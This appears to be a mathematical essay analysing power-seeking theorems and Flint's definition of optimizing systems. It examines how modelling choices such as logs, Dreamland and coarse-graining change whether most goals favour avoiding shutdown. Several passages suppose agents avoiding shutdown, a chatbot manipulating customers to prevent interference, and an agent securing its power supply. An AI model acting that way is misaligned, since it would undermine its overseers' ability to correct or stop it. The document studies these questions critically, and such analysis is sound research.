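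Any result obtained this way is about the person's options. If a gardener can prune a tree in many ways, the theorems may show that keeping the tree alive is better for most of the gardener's goals, but they don't show that the tree has a reason to do anything.

#### Comparing systems with different targets

A third approach uses many systems, each with its own target set. Thermostats, for example, are retargetable, so one can be set to hold a room at 18 degrees and another of the same model to hold it at 22. Each has one future from a given starting temperature, but together they have several.

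These futures need not make up a full option set, because an option set includes the results of every policy. A heater that can be on or off at each of eight temperatures has 2⁸ = 256 possible policies. A dial that turns the heater on below some temperature and off above it gives only nine of them, including always on and always off. A copy found among all 256 might rely on policies that no dial setting produces. One can either treat the person at the dial as the agent and the settings as the actions, or use theorems about retargetability, which count the settings directly.

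The reviewer of Flint's essay suggests that a range of targets is still not enough for agency, and argues that an agent can steer many universes without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas an optimizing system only has to steer one. This is a reasonable point about the word "agent", but the copy condition doesn't depend on it, because option sets describe a single environment with known rules.

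### Why an exactly described closed system has no basins

A commenter on Flint's essay raised the more basic objection that no closed physical system can behave as the definition requires. The commenter's example was a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil and air. Growth releases heat, and the warmer contents of the box can be arranged in more ways than the original contents could, even though the grown mushroom looks like a very special arrangement of atoms.

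The objection rests on Liouville's theorem, a result in classical mechanics. Each possible state of a closed system, given by the position and momentum of every particle, is a point in a space with many dimensions. As the points in any region of that space move forward in time, the region may stretch into thin, tangled threads, but its volume never changes. A broad basin therefore can't shrink into a small target set.

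For a ball with friction, the total volume stays constant once one includes the atoms of the track, the air and the ball itself, which friction warms. The area shrinks if one tracks only the ball's position x and speed v. Suppose that v changes at the rate F(x) − kv, where F is the force from the slope divided by the ball's mass and k is the strength of the friction. The area of a region of starting points in the plane of x and v is then multiplied by e^(−kt) after a time t. With k = 0.5 per second, less than 1% of the area is left after ten seconds.

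If k is zero, the area doesn't shrink even in the short description, and a ball released on the slope rocks back and forth forever. The satellite is in the same situation as long as it meets no air. In a low orbit it meets some air, so it could count as an optimizing system if the target set is "wreckage on the ground".

#### The same argument with a finite list

In a finite system, the counterpart of volume preservation is reversibility. The present state determines the past, so two different states can never lead to the same next state. The rule therefore permutes the states, which means that every state is on a cycle and the system eventually returns to where it started.

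No permutation has a basin larger than its attractor. A permutation never moves two states to the same state, so if the system never leaves a set of states, the states in that set already move to every state in it, and no outside state can enter. The six-cell rule is not a permutation, because it sends cells 1, 2 and 3 to cell 2.

Adding actions doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose each action is a reversible rule on a finite list of states. Repeating an action eventually returns the system to where it started, so the agent can undo every move. It can never enter a state with no exit, which rules out the usual way of modelling shutdown. In the limit of perfect patience, all the states it can move between have the same POWER, because the time needed to get from one to another stops mattering. These conclusions are a further derivation from reversibility and the definition of POWER. They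 imply that many of the differences the theorems identify exist only in incomplete descriptions of the system.

### Coarse descriptions and waste heat

One reply to the objection is that nobody describes a ball atom by atom. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), groups a system's exact states (microstates) into larger classes (macrostates). The probability of moving from one macrostate to another is the fraction of the first one's microstates that end up in the second after one step. Several macrostates can then lead to the same macrostate, even though the microstates evolve reversibly.

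Suppose, for example, that cells 1 and 3 each correspond to one microstate and cell 2 corresponds to 998. Cell 2 has more because the heat released when the ball rolls down can spread over the surroundings in many ways. Suppose also that the exact rule sends the microstates of cells 1 and 3 into cell 2. Since the rule is a permutation, it must send two microstates of cell 2 out of that cell. In the coarse description, a ball in cell 1 or 3 always rolls to cell 2, and a ball in cell 2 has about a 0.2% chance of leaving at each step. With a realistic number of microstates, this chance would be so small that nobody would ever see the ball leave.

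This reply makes the basin possible but changes the meaning of "small". Cell 2 is one of three cells, but it contains 998 of the 1,000 microstates. Flint says the universe as a whole is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one, because its most disordered configurations make up nearly all of its possible configurations. By the same count, a ball in a sealed room would not qualify either. The target set is small only if one counts the ball's positions and ignores the arrangement of heat, so anyone who calls something an optimizing system has to specify what they are counting.

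The other reply is to treat the system as open. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source, or requiring the system to move towards its target set only until some time limit. Another commenter added that the system also needs somewhere to send its disorder. In the finite example, the surroundings can record where the ball began. If the air starts still, a ball from cell 1 might leave it in pattern A and a ball from cell 3 in pattern B, while a ball already in cell 2 leaves it still. The three starting conditions then lead to three different final conditions, all with the ball in cell 2.

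If the ball and the air together have only finitely many states, the ball must eventually climb back to cell 1, so Flint's time limit is useful even when the surroundings are large.

Daniel C describes two other ways to concentrate one part of a system without shrinking the whole. One is for the controller to absorb the disorder into its own memory. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door between two halves of a box of gas, does this when it lets molecules through in only one direction. The gas becomes more orderly, but the demon has to record where each molecule came from, because otherwise two different pasts would lead to the same present state.

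Alternatively, the device can use information it already has. Suppose its memory correctly records whether the ball is in cell 1, 2 or 3, and it uses this record to move the ball to cell 2. There are three possible combinations of memory and position both before and after the move, so neither the memory nor the surroundings need to become more disordered. The device can do this only once per record, because afterwards the memory contains no information about where the ball is.

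Under both replies, the six-cell track can serve as a decision problem, provided that its cells are macrostates and the heat goes somewhere outside the description. The controller's memory may still matter. If the device at cell 3 has to record each ball it handles, it can push only while it has free memory. Cell 3 with free memory and cell 3 with full memory are then different states with different option sets, but a list of six cells treats them as one.

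## Comparing sets of attractors in the long run

A description by basins gives the attractor that each configuration leads to, but not how long the system takes to get there or which states it passes through. The copy condition depends on these details because it has to hold at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues' results on average reward don't depend on them, so these results are the part of the theory that best suits a description by basins.

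### Recurrent state distributions

A recurrent state distribution is the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. It is the limit of 1 − γ times the policy's visit distribution as γ approaches 1. For example, the robot that starts at R1, crosses to R2 and stays there has a discounted time of 1 at R1 and γ/(1 − γ) at R2. Multiplying these by 1 − γ gives 1 − γ and γ, which approach 0 and 1. A robot that starts at R2 and stays there has the same recurrent state distribution.

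From the junction, the robot has six recurrent state distributions. In the long run, it can spend all its time at Off, L1, R1 or R2, or split its time equally between the two spots in either room. The doorways have a share of zero in all six.

In a finite system with a fixed, deterministic rule, every state in a basin has the attractor's recurrent state distribution. On the six-cell track without a device, a ball that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 spends all its time in cell 2 in the long run. With the device at the ridge, cell 3 has two distributions, all the time in cell 2 or all the time in cell 5. Cell 2 still has only the first, so cell 3's set contains a copy of cell 2's set without any relabelling. The all-discount-rates condition failed for these two cells, but Turner and colleagues prove that a copy among recurrent state distributions is enough to compare POWER in the limit of perfect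 patience. In that limit, if rewards are independent and uniform, cell 3 has a POWER of 2/3 and cell 2 has a POWER of 1/2.

Average reward ignores the path to an attractor, even when the path is so long that only the path matters in practice. A diamond at room temperature is, strictly speaking, in the basin of graphite, but it changes too slowly to matter to any owner. An agent that maximizes average reward would care only about the graphite.

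Noise causes a related problem. If heat occasionally knocks the ball out of either well, the ball visits both wells in the long run, in proportions that do not depend on where it started, so a single push over the ridge does not change the average. These results therefore require wells that hold the ball permanently, or a model that assumes they do.

### Theorem 6.13

The theorem compares two groups of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from the same starting state. Call them the small group and the large group, and call any other distribution a rival if it is strictly best for some goal. There are two conditions:

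- Some swap of state labels turns every distribution in the small group into one in the large group.
- No rival spends time in any state that either group uses.

If both hold, then in every orbit the large group contains a best option for at least as many goals as the small group does. The inequality is strict if the large group has a distribution outside the copy that is strictly best for some goal.

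This settles a comparison that the stricter condition could not. Let the small group contain only Off, and let the large group contain the left room's two distributions, staying at L1 and alternating between L1 and L2. Swapping Off with L1 gives the required copy of the small group inside the large one. The rivals, staying at R1 and staying at R2, share no states with either group. So at least as many goals favour ending up in the left room as favour shutdown, and the result is strict because alternating is best for a goal that rewards only L2. The doorway DL, which prevented the comparison at other discount rates, no longer affects it.

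The condition on rivals is easy to overlook. Imagine a smaller world with only the states Off, L1 and L2. The robot starts at L1, where it can stay, step to L2 and back, or shut down. Suppose someone compares shutting down with *staying* at L1 and leaves alternation out of both groups. Swapping Off with L1 turns each option into the other, which suggests a tie. With rewards of 3, 2 and 0 there are six permutations:

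| Off | L1 | L2 | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | shut down |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | shut down |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | shut down (2, against 1.5 for alternating) |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | stay at L1 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | stay at L1 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | alternate (2.5, against 2 for staying) |

Shutting down is best for three goals and staying at L1 for two. Alternation, which also uses L1, replaces staying at L1 as the best option for one goal but doesn't replace shutting down for any. Grouping alternation with staying at L1 makes the count three goals each.

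Two attractors never share a state under the same deterministic policy. But different policies can produce overlapping attractors in the same place, as staying and alternating do in the left room. It is therefore safest to group attractors by place, so that all those the agent could produce in one region of the configuration space are on the same side of the comparison.

### Single resting states

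Corollary 6.14 is the special case in which the small group is a single resting state and the large group is everything else the agent could do in the long run. If the agent can reach at least one other resting state with certainty, swapping the two states gives the copy of the small group inside the large one. The second condition holds because no long-run options lie outside the two groups. The result is strict if there is a third resting state.

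The corollary concerns where an agent stays, and it doesn't imply that the agent avoids passing through other states. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Most goals favour settling somewhere else, but the robot may cross the centre many times. An agent that enters a state with no exit, however, also stays there. They use this to apply the corollary to avoiding shutdown, provided that shutdown is such a state.

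The same reasoning applies to a ball that a device can steer into any of ten wells. If all the rewards are different, each well is the best one for a tenth of their permutations. So for any well, including the one where the ball ends up, most goals are better served by a different one.

### How large the majority is

Suppose a device at the start of a track can send a ball into one well on the left, A, or into either of two wells on the right, B and C, and the ball then stays there permanently. Swapping A with B maps the left-hand option onto one of the right-hand options, with C left over, so sending the ball right serves most goals better.

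If the rewards are all different, the right is best for exactly 2/3 of the permutations, because the highest of the three rewards that matter is equally likely to be at A, B or C.

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* has an example with the same layout, in which an agent can either take candy or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. When rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, waiting is optimal for half of the goals if the agent cares only about the next step, because it compares the candy with the waiting itself. If the agent is very patient, waiting is optimal for two thirds of the goals.

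Turner generalized the fraction in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If the large group contains n suitable copies of the small one, it does at least as well as the small group for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. The argument for n = 2 uses the two swaps available in the example. If A is strictly best for a goal, swapping the rewards of A and B gives a goal for which B is strictly best, and swapping those of A and C gives one for which C is. These two goals are different, and no other goal that favours A leads to either of them. Every orbit therefore contains at least twice as many goals that favour the right as goals that favour the left.

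The post describes suitable copies as disjoint, which has to mean that they share no states, not just that they are different options. For example, let the left side be a forced cycle between two cells, and let the right side have three cells, where the ball can settle into a cycle between any two but can't rest. The right then contains three different copies of the left-hand cycle. If all three counted, the bound would be 3/4. But six goals reward a single state, one for each of the five cells and one for the start. The left is strictly best for two of them, so the right is among the best for only four, or 2/3. Any two copies share a cell, so only one counts, and the guaranteed fraction is 1/2.

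With many separate copies, the fraction approaches 1. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an example from noughts and crosses against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In one position, one move continues the game and allows a choice of five final boards, while every other move ends the game at once. For a patient player with independent, identically distributed rewards, the continuing move is best with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10. The continuing move offers five copies of what any one of the others offers, and it is best five times as often.

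The bound counts only whole copies. Turner's example is an agent with 2 final states if it dies and 51 if it lives, which gives 25 separate copies and a bound of 25/26, or about 96.15%. He conjectured that the remaining state could be counted too, for a bound of 51/53, or about 96.23%. When every option is a single resting state, the higher bound follows directly, because the highest reward is equally likely to be at any of the 53 states. The conjecture is harder to prove when each option consists of several states.

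The expression n/(n + 1) also gives the POWER of a state from which a very patient agent can choose among n resting states, if rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Here it is an average reward per step rather than a share of goals.

### When wells become cycles

The attractors compared so far match because they have the same internal form, but physical attractors often differ in form. A marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, while a pendulum clock settles into a steady swing that continues for as long as its weight drives it.

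Suppose we add a motor to each of the two right-hand wells. A ball that enters the first well moves back and forth between cells B1 and B2 forever, and one that enters the second does the same between C1 and C2. The device can still control which well the ball enters, but it can't stop the motors. The six states are the start, the left-hand well A, B1, B2, C1 and C2.

The copy condition now fails. A ball at rest in A has a single share of 1, while a ball in either cycle has two shares of 1/2. Relabelling moves these numbers to other states without changing them, so no swap can turn a resting state into a cycle. More generally, if two attractors have different lists of shares when each is written in descending order, neither is a copy of the other.

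The right still has an advantage on average. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A cycle is worth the mean of its two rewards, and the probability that this mean is below x is 2x² for x up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − x)² for larger x. The left is best if its reward is above both cycles' means. The probability of this is the integral of the squared expression from 0 to 1. The lower half of the range contributes 1/40 and the upper half 1/3 + 1/40, for a total of 23/60. The right is therefore best with probability 37/60, about 62%, compared with 67% when its attractors were resting states.

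But the theorem covers every orbit, and an average over orbits can hide exceptions. For example, the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0 and 0 can be distributed over the six states in 6!/2 = 360 ways, because two of them are equal. The next table sorts these by the reward at A.

| Reward at A | Permutations | Left is best in | When the left loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | never |
| 0.99 | 60 | 60 | never, since the best possible cycle, 1 with 0.97, is worth 0.985 |
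| 0.97 | 60 | 48 | when 1 and 0.99 are in the same cycle |
| 0.90 | 60 | 24 | when any two of 1, 0.99 and 0.97 are in the same cycle |
| 0 | 120 | 0 | always |
| Total | 360 | 192 | |

In the third row, where A has 0.97, the left loses when one cycle holds both 1 and 0.99. There are two choices of cycle, two orders within it, and three ways to place 0.90 and the two zeros in the remaining states, which makes 12 losses. In the fourth row, where A has 0.90, the left wins only if one of 1, 0.99 and 0.97 is at the start and one is in each cycle. There are six ways to assign them and four ways to choose their positions within the cycles, which makes 24 wins.

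The left is best in 192 permutations and the right in 168. So in this orbit most goals favour the side with *fewer* attractors.

A resting state is good if its one reward is high, whereas a cycle is good only if both of its rewards are high. In this orbit four of the six rewards are close to the maximum and two are zero, so A is likely to have a high reward and at least one of the cycles is likely to contain a zero. In other orbits, the right is best for more goals. When each goal rewards only one state, for example, the right is best for four goals and the left for one. So when attractors have different forms, which side is best for most goals depends on the rewards as well as the number of attractors on each side.

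The result holds again if the left-hand well also has a motor that forces a two-cell cycle, because the right then contains two separate copies of that cycle and is at least as good for 2/3 of every orbit. It also holds if the device can instead stop the right-hand motors with the ball in either cell, which gives the right four resting states and raises the fraction to 4/5. Longer cycles weaken the right's advantage. If each right-hand cycle has 100 cells and the left is a resting state, the right is better with a probability of only about 52% under uniform rewards, because the mean of 100 random rewards is almost always close to 1/2.

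### Detours and shared attractors

Theorem 6.13 compares sets of attractors where the agent could end up. To infer the agent's first move, one also needs to know which attractors each move can lead to, and two moves may lead to some of the same ones.

An action can also lead to more POWER and yet be optimal for fewer goals, as in an example from an appendix by Turner and colleagues. A track with a ledge gives the same numbers as that example. From the start, the device can send the ball to the ledge or straight to a fork. If the ball is on the ledge, the device can keep it there forever or send it on to the fork. At the fork, the device can send the ball into either of two wells.

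The ball can settle in three places from the ledge but only two from the fork, which is why the ledge's POWER is 3/4 and the fork's is 2/3. But if one of the wells has the highest reward, going by the ledge makes the ball spend a step there that it could have spent in that well. An agent with γ close to 1 therefore sends the ball to the ledge only if the ledge has the highest reward, which happens for a third of the goals.

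An agent that cared only about average reward wouldn't mind losing a step, so going by the ledge would be among its best moves for every goal. The example therefore depends on the small difference between extreme patience and the limit of perfect patience, which the average-reward results don't account for.

When options overlap, the action that leaves more states reachable can be optimal less often, even in the limit. Rohin Shah summarized the theorems in the Alignment Newsletter, and a reader objected that the summary needed a broader exception for loops. Shah worked out a counterexample. An agent in state S can move to Z and come back, or move one way to A and from there to B. It can also stay in any of the four states. It can reach all four states from Z, but only two from A. However, a policy takes the same action every time the agent is in S, so a policy that goes to Z can only settle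 there or alternate between Z and S, while one that goes to A can settle at A or B. If the four states have different rewards, going to A is best for half of the permutations of those rewards and going to Z for a quarter. Shah corrected the summary, which now assumes that the two actions lead to "different, disjoint parts of the state space".

For a system with basins, this means each action must take the system into a region from which it can't reach the other action's attractors. Pushing a ball over a ridge meets this condition if nothing can push it back. Turner and colleagues suggest that such choices are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

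*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives an everyday case in which the condition fails. Driving to the nearest airport is a good first move towards most places on Earth, but not for someone with a private jet that can take off from where it is and fly anywhere. The airport still gives access to just as many destinations, but the jet's owner no longer has to go there to reach them.

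Shared attractors also affect a series of choices. Suppose the ball passes two forks. At each one the device can drop it into a well or let it roll on, and after the second fork there is a choice of two more wells. If the exits at the two forks lead to different wells, there are four wells, and rolling past both forks is optimal for half of the permutations of four different rewards. If both exits lead to the same well, there are three wells, and rolling past both forks is optimal for 2/3 of the permutations of three different rewards. Rolling past the first fork then rules nothing out, because the ball can still reach the shared well from the second. Multiplying a separate fraction for each fork would count that well twice.

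### Systems with a fixed target

All these results compare goals in a given environment. They imply nothing about which attractor a particular system will reach once its goal is fixed.

A fraction close to 1 doesn't change this, nor does it measure how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad points out that a sound argument that many agents will pursue some means doesn't establish how far they will go to get it. Suppose a device can drop a marble into any of a million identical holes. For any given hole, a huge majority of goals favor a different one, though the choice has no important consequences.

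In May 2023 Turner added a note to both posts, calling each "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. In practice, he wrote, a reward usually adjusts the network that chooses the actions. Permuting the rewards in a model therefore need not correspond to giving a trained system a different goal.

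The gap is easy to see in a simpler system, such as a thermostat with eleven settings from 15 to 25 degrees. Ten of the settings lead to a room temperature other than 20 degrees, but a thermostat set to 20 will still hold the room at 20.

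## Choosing the states, and how the choice changes the verdict

The thermostat has eleven settings because its dial has eleven marks. With the same heater and room but a mark for every tenth of a degree, it would have 101 settings, and 100 of them, instead of ten, would lead to a temperature other than 20 degrees. In this example a finer division only makes the majority larger, but in other cases it can create a majority or remove one.

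### One shutdown, counted four ways

Suppose a machine controls a lamp. It first chooses whether to carry on or shut down. If it carries on, it turns the lamp red or green three times, and the lamp keeps the third colour permanently. Shutting down disconnects the machine from the lamp, which stays dark.

Let each goal assign a number to every complete sequence of lamp colours. Carrying on can lead to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences, and shutting down leads only to the dark sequence. The dark sequence can be swapped with any of the eight, so by the n/(n + 1) bound, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down for at least 8/9 of the permutations of any goal. If the nine numbers all differ, the fraction is exactly 8/9.

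Suppose we add a log of the commands the machine attempts. The log keeps running after shutdown, when the commands no longer reach the lamp, so eight different logs are possible whether the machine shuts down or carries on. Swapping each shutdown outcome with the carrying-on outcome that has the same three commands pairs every goal that favours carrying on with one that favours shutting down, so the tendency to favour carrying on disappears.

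Coarser descriptions are possible too. The table gives the share of permutations for which carrying on is best when all the numbers in a goal differ.

| What counts as a distinct outcome | Outcomes after carrying on | Outcomes after shutting down | Share favouring carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected or disconnected | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Final colour | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sequence of colours | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
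| Sequence of colours and log | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

The lamp and the machine behave identically in all four rows. More detail raises the fraction as long as it separates things the machine can affect only while connected. The log also separates things the machine can affect afterwards, so it brings the fraction back to a half.

### Goals over histories

The last two rows use goals that rate a whole history, whereas the goals in the earlier theorems give each state a reward and add the rewards up over time. Turner extended the theorems to cover both kinds. He noticed that the proofs need only a finite set of options, each a lottery over outcomes, and an agent that picks the option with the highest expected value. A decision problem with states and rewards is one way to produce such a set.

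If nothing is random, each option is a single history, and any history can be swapped with any other. We can then check for a copy by counting histories, because the larger set always contains a copy of the smaller one. An extra corridor square broke the copy for the robot at the junction, but it makes no difference here.

The majorities can be enormous. In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the start, none of its later actions have any effect. He calculates that a random goal is about 10¹¹⁷ times less likely to favour that first flip than two atoms chosen at random from the universe are to be the same atom. The majority is much smaller for an agent that maximizes average reward over states, because only the final image then matters and there are far fewer possible final images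 than histories.

If goals rate histories of actions as well as observations, the count is even, as in the last row of the table. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for such goals would tend to look like "random twitching".

One of his readers connected this with an experiment on chess programs. Someone gave a program a random evaluation function that assigned arbitrary values to positions, and had it play against itself at different search depths. The deeper searches consistently won. They tended to choose moves that left their own pieces with more legal moves, since a branch with more end positions is more likely to contain an extreme value. The effect depends on some moves leading to more distinct positions than others. If they all led to the same number, no move would be more likely than another to get the highest value.

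### The unrolled tree

The log comes from an objection to Turner's theorems. Turner quotes it in *MDPs are not subjective*, and another version of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, attributes it to a commenter, Ofer. Ofer imagines a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, so the graph of states is a tree. If the same number of actions is also available in every state, all the tree's branches are alike. Ofer infers that every state then has the same POWER when rewards are drawn independently from one distribution.

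In a tree of finite depth, this holds only for states at the same depth, because states nearer the root can reach more end points. That is still enough for the objection, because two actions available at the same state lead to states at the same depth.

Turner once agreed that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions, but *MDPs are not subjective* argues that the states depend on how the agent is built and how its surroundings behave. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man receives an input, such as the game screen, and outputs an action. Once its designers have chosen how to encode both, the game's rules determine which state follows which. Turner accepts that most goals would favour dying immediately if being caught by the red ghost counted as "5 googolplex" different end states, but the program's encoding does not represent it that way.

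Another reader objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. An encoding of Pac-Man could have just three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then give no advantage, as in the first row of the table. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding. He wrote that to predict what agents will do, one has to combine the facts about the environment with beliefs about which agents people will build and what their rewards will be.

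Ofer also described a chatbot that sells things, whose state is all the text in the conversation so far. Whether the branches are even depends on whether the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window. Turner agreed. In the version that includes those messages, no action is useful for most goals, and Turner saw no problem with that result. Ofer thought a sufficiently capable chatbot would still have reason to manipulate the customer and prevent interference. Turner replied that this might be true for a particular goal, such as maximizing payments, but instrumental convergence requires it to be true for most goals.

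They disagreed mainly about which goals to count. Turner pointed out that a goal from the original model keeps its preferences when one adds a log, because it gives the same value to states that differ only in their logs. If only these goals count, carrying on again wins for 8/9 of them in the lamp example. If every way of distributing the same numbers over all sixteen outcomes counts, most of the goals depend on the log, and neither option wins.

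Ofer proposed weighting goals by how likely people are to meet an agent that pursues them, which would favour simple goals. Goals that give an arbitrary value to every possible log would get little weight, because their descriptions roughly double in length with each additional two-way choice. Turner doubted that simplicity would settle the question, because some simple goals also depend on the log, such as rewarding a machine for every "red" command it attempts, whether or not the lamp responds.

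Turner's answer works for a particular agent whose inputs and possible rewards are known. It helps less with a physical system that has no encoding, such as a ball or a tree, where the modeller has to choose the states on other grounds.

### Shutdown when the world keeps changing

In the robot example, shutdown is a single state with no exit. If the states are physical configurations instead, the state keeps changing after shutdown as dust settles on the robot and the sun rises and sets, so it isn't obvious that the theorems apply.

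Suppose a robot can shut down or settle permanently in either of two rooms, and the state also includes whether it is day or night. Shutdown is then a cycle between "off by day" and "off by night", so corollary 6.14, which requires a single resting state, does not apply. Settling in a room is also a cycle between day and night, and swapping the two "off" states with that room's two states turns the shutdown cycle into a copy in that room. The two rooms' copies share no states, so for an agent that maximizes average reward, some room is at least as good as shutdown for at least 2/3 of every orbit.

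A changing world is therefore not a problem if the robot can stay on and leave the world exactly as it would be if the robot were off. Idling often comes close to this, but an idle robot may draw power, or its owner may scrap robots that are off and keep idle ones. In either case the two futures differ by more than labels, so idling no longer provides the copy.

Shutdown can also be several states because the robot chooses how to shut down. Suppose a robot can walk to any of four rooms and, in each, either stay on permanently or switch itself off for good. If "off" is one state, there are four resting states with the robot on and one with it off, so a robot that maximizes average reward does best to stay on for 4/5 of the permutations of different rewards. If the state also records where the robot switches off, there are four resting states of each kind, and staying on is best for only 1/2.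 Switching off in its current room is best for only 1/8, so under most goals the robot would still avoid shutting down here and now. This distinction is less contrived than the unread blog, since an owner might well care whether the robot is blocking a doorway when it switches off.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when something pushes it beyond the rim of its basin. The theorems count only outcomes that the agent can choose between, so death doesn't offer more options just because a tree has far more dead configurations than living ones. A gardener who fells a tree and walks away has only one future available, even though the wood could in principle rot into countless arrangements.

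#### Exact physics as a log

A complete physical description may already contain something like Ofer's log. If a disconnected robot keeps sending commands, the currents in its circuits warm the air slightly differently for each sequence of commands, and a list of every molecule's position and speed would reflect the difference. Turner notes that reversible dynamics with full observation amount to the case of goals over actions, because each sequence of actions leads to a different state of the world.

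Even if each action follows a reversible rule, the state may not record every past action. On a ring of cells, a step clockwise and a step anticlockwise are both reversible, but taking one of each leads back to the starting cell in either order, so the final state doesn't show which came first. The state of a finite world also can't hold a complete record forever. Ten two-way choices have 1,024 possible sequences, so in a world with 1,000 states, some sequences must end in the same state.

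Turner adds that reversibility does not remove the tendency if the agent can't observe everything. If the machine's goals concern only the colours it sees, there are still eight possible sequences if it stays on and one if it shuts down, whatever happens to the air. A robot with no current in its circuits also attempts no commands, so it has only one future after shutdown, even under an exact description.

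### Dreamland

Thorstad changes the shutdown state in the opposite way, giving the robot more to do there. He replaces shutdown with Dreamland, where the robot counts sheep and can move from any state to any other in one step.

Three states are enough for Dreamland to contain a copy of the right-hand room, if the robot can also stay in each of them. The entry state stands in for the doorway, and the other two stand in for the inner spots. A larger Dreamland produces a larger majority. Suppose it has 96 states, all rewards differ, and the robot maximizes average reward. With the four inner spots of the two rooms, that makes 100 states where the highest reward could be. The highest reward is in Dreamland in 96% of permutations, so going there is the better choice in at least 96% of them.

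Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Anyone who accepts the result must also accept that shutdown avoidance is easy to fix, since designers could teach agents about Dreamland. Anyone who rejects it can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the dream states as substantially alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he argues that it abandons the counting argument. If replacing one shutdown state with a hundred makes little difference to what agents do, then having only one shutdown state is weak evidence that they will avoid shutdown.

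Turner's remark about the red ghost in effect accepts the first option as far as the mathematics goes. If the agent's encoding separates the dream states and its goals can value them differently, most permutations favour entering. It doesn't follow that Dreamland would work as a safety measure. An agent whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley gains nothing from counting sheep, even if it knows about Dreamland. The model also makes Dreamland permanent, whereas a real one would run on a computer that someone could unplug, so an agent that wanted to stay there might have reason to secure the power supply before entering.

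The second option is more promising, and it gives up less than Thorstad suggests. Suppose a goal's reward must be the same in all the dream states but can differ between the inner spots of the rooms. Dreamland then counts as one state, which is best only if its reward is higher than those of L1, R1 and R2. If these rewards all differ, that happens in at most a quarter of the permutations. The count again favours the rooms, but it now depends on a premise about which states can differ in reward, and that premise can't be derived from the theorem. Thorstad is right that the number of states alone proves little. A defender of the theorem has to explain why rewards could differ between two spots in a room but not between two ways of counting sheep.

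### Dummy dimensions

A commenter on Flint's essay raised a similar problem about basins. One can add any number of dummy dimensions to a configuration space, with a rule that resets them to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as one likes without changing the size of the target set, so any system with an attractor can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. Similarly, the basin of a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero grows with the amount of memory the variable takes up.

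On the six-cell track without a device, the basin of cell 2 contains three configurations, including the target itself. Adding ten switches that all return to zero at the next step multiplies that number by 2¹⁰, so 3,072 configurations now lead to a single configuration, although the ball moves exactly as before. In a real machine, the information about the old switch positions would have to go into the surroundings, but a coarse description leaves that out.

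The switches affect the copy condition much less. With the device at the ridge, and for any given setting of the switches, cell 3 still has two options and cell 1 still has one, and swapping cells 1 and 3 still provides the copy. No action affects the switches, so they add no options. A log can add options because the agent's actions determine what it contains. An irrelevant detail can therefore inflate a basin even if nothing controls it, but it can enlarge an agent's option set only if the agent can affect it.

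Continuous configuration spaces make it even harder to say how large a basin is. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root program that ends in a small interval around the answer. The interval and the set of positive starting values are infinite sets of the same size, so counting configurations doesn't show that the target is smaller.

The lengths do differ, but they depend on the scale. The target interval, from 1.40 to 1.43, has length 0.03, while the positive numbers have infinite length. Recording each estimate x as x/(1 + x) instead leaves the program and its path unchanged, but the positive numbers then fill an interval of length 1, and the target takes up about 0.5% of it.

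Whether something is an attractor depends less on such choices. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) defines attractors using a measure, a rule for assigning sizes to sets of states. The definition uses the measure only to set aside sets of size zero, such as a single point on a line, so the result does not depend on which measure is chosen. Flint's requirement that the target be small compared with the basin does depend on the measure.

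### Three ways to choose the states

One remedy is to separate two states only if the goals under discussion could plausibly value them differently. Engineers do something similar when they model a vehicle approaching a target and record only the distance between the two, because the objective doesn't depend on their separate positions. In the lamp example, this rule would keep the colours and probably drop the log of commands that had no effect. It would also merge the sheep-counting states of Dreamland and drop the dummy switches. However, the rule depends on what the modeller finds plausible, and a modeller who already expects agents to avoid shutdown may find plausible exactly the distinctions that support that result. Modellers should therefore give their reasons for each distinction before they count.

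The commenter who proposed the dummy dimensions suggested another remedy, using the simplest description, but suspected that the result would still depend on prior assumptions about what is simple. A more basic problem is that the simplest description has only one state. It predicts its own next state perfectly, so simplicity needs some further requirement to be useful.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) addresses how to choose a coarse-graining, a rule for merging detailed states into broader ones. The best description depends on which attribute one chooses to maximize and which constraints the description must meet. A shared criterion can make different observers' choices less arbitrary, but several coarse-grainings may still tie for best. For the lamp, the modeller still has to decide which goals matter, because the simplest description has two outcomes after carrying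 on if it must express every goal about the final colour, and eight if it must express every goal about the sequence.

Turner's remedy is to use the distinctions that the controller makes. These are easier to check than plausibility or simplicity, because one can inspect an artificial agent's inputs. Some of these distinctions may still be irrelevant to the agent's goals. For example, a reward that a small network computes from the screen can't assign values independently to 5 googolplex end states, even if the encoding separates them. The inputs may also leave out things that matter, since a robot's goal might concern a vase in another room that its camera can't see.

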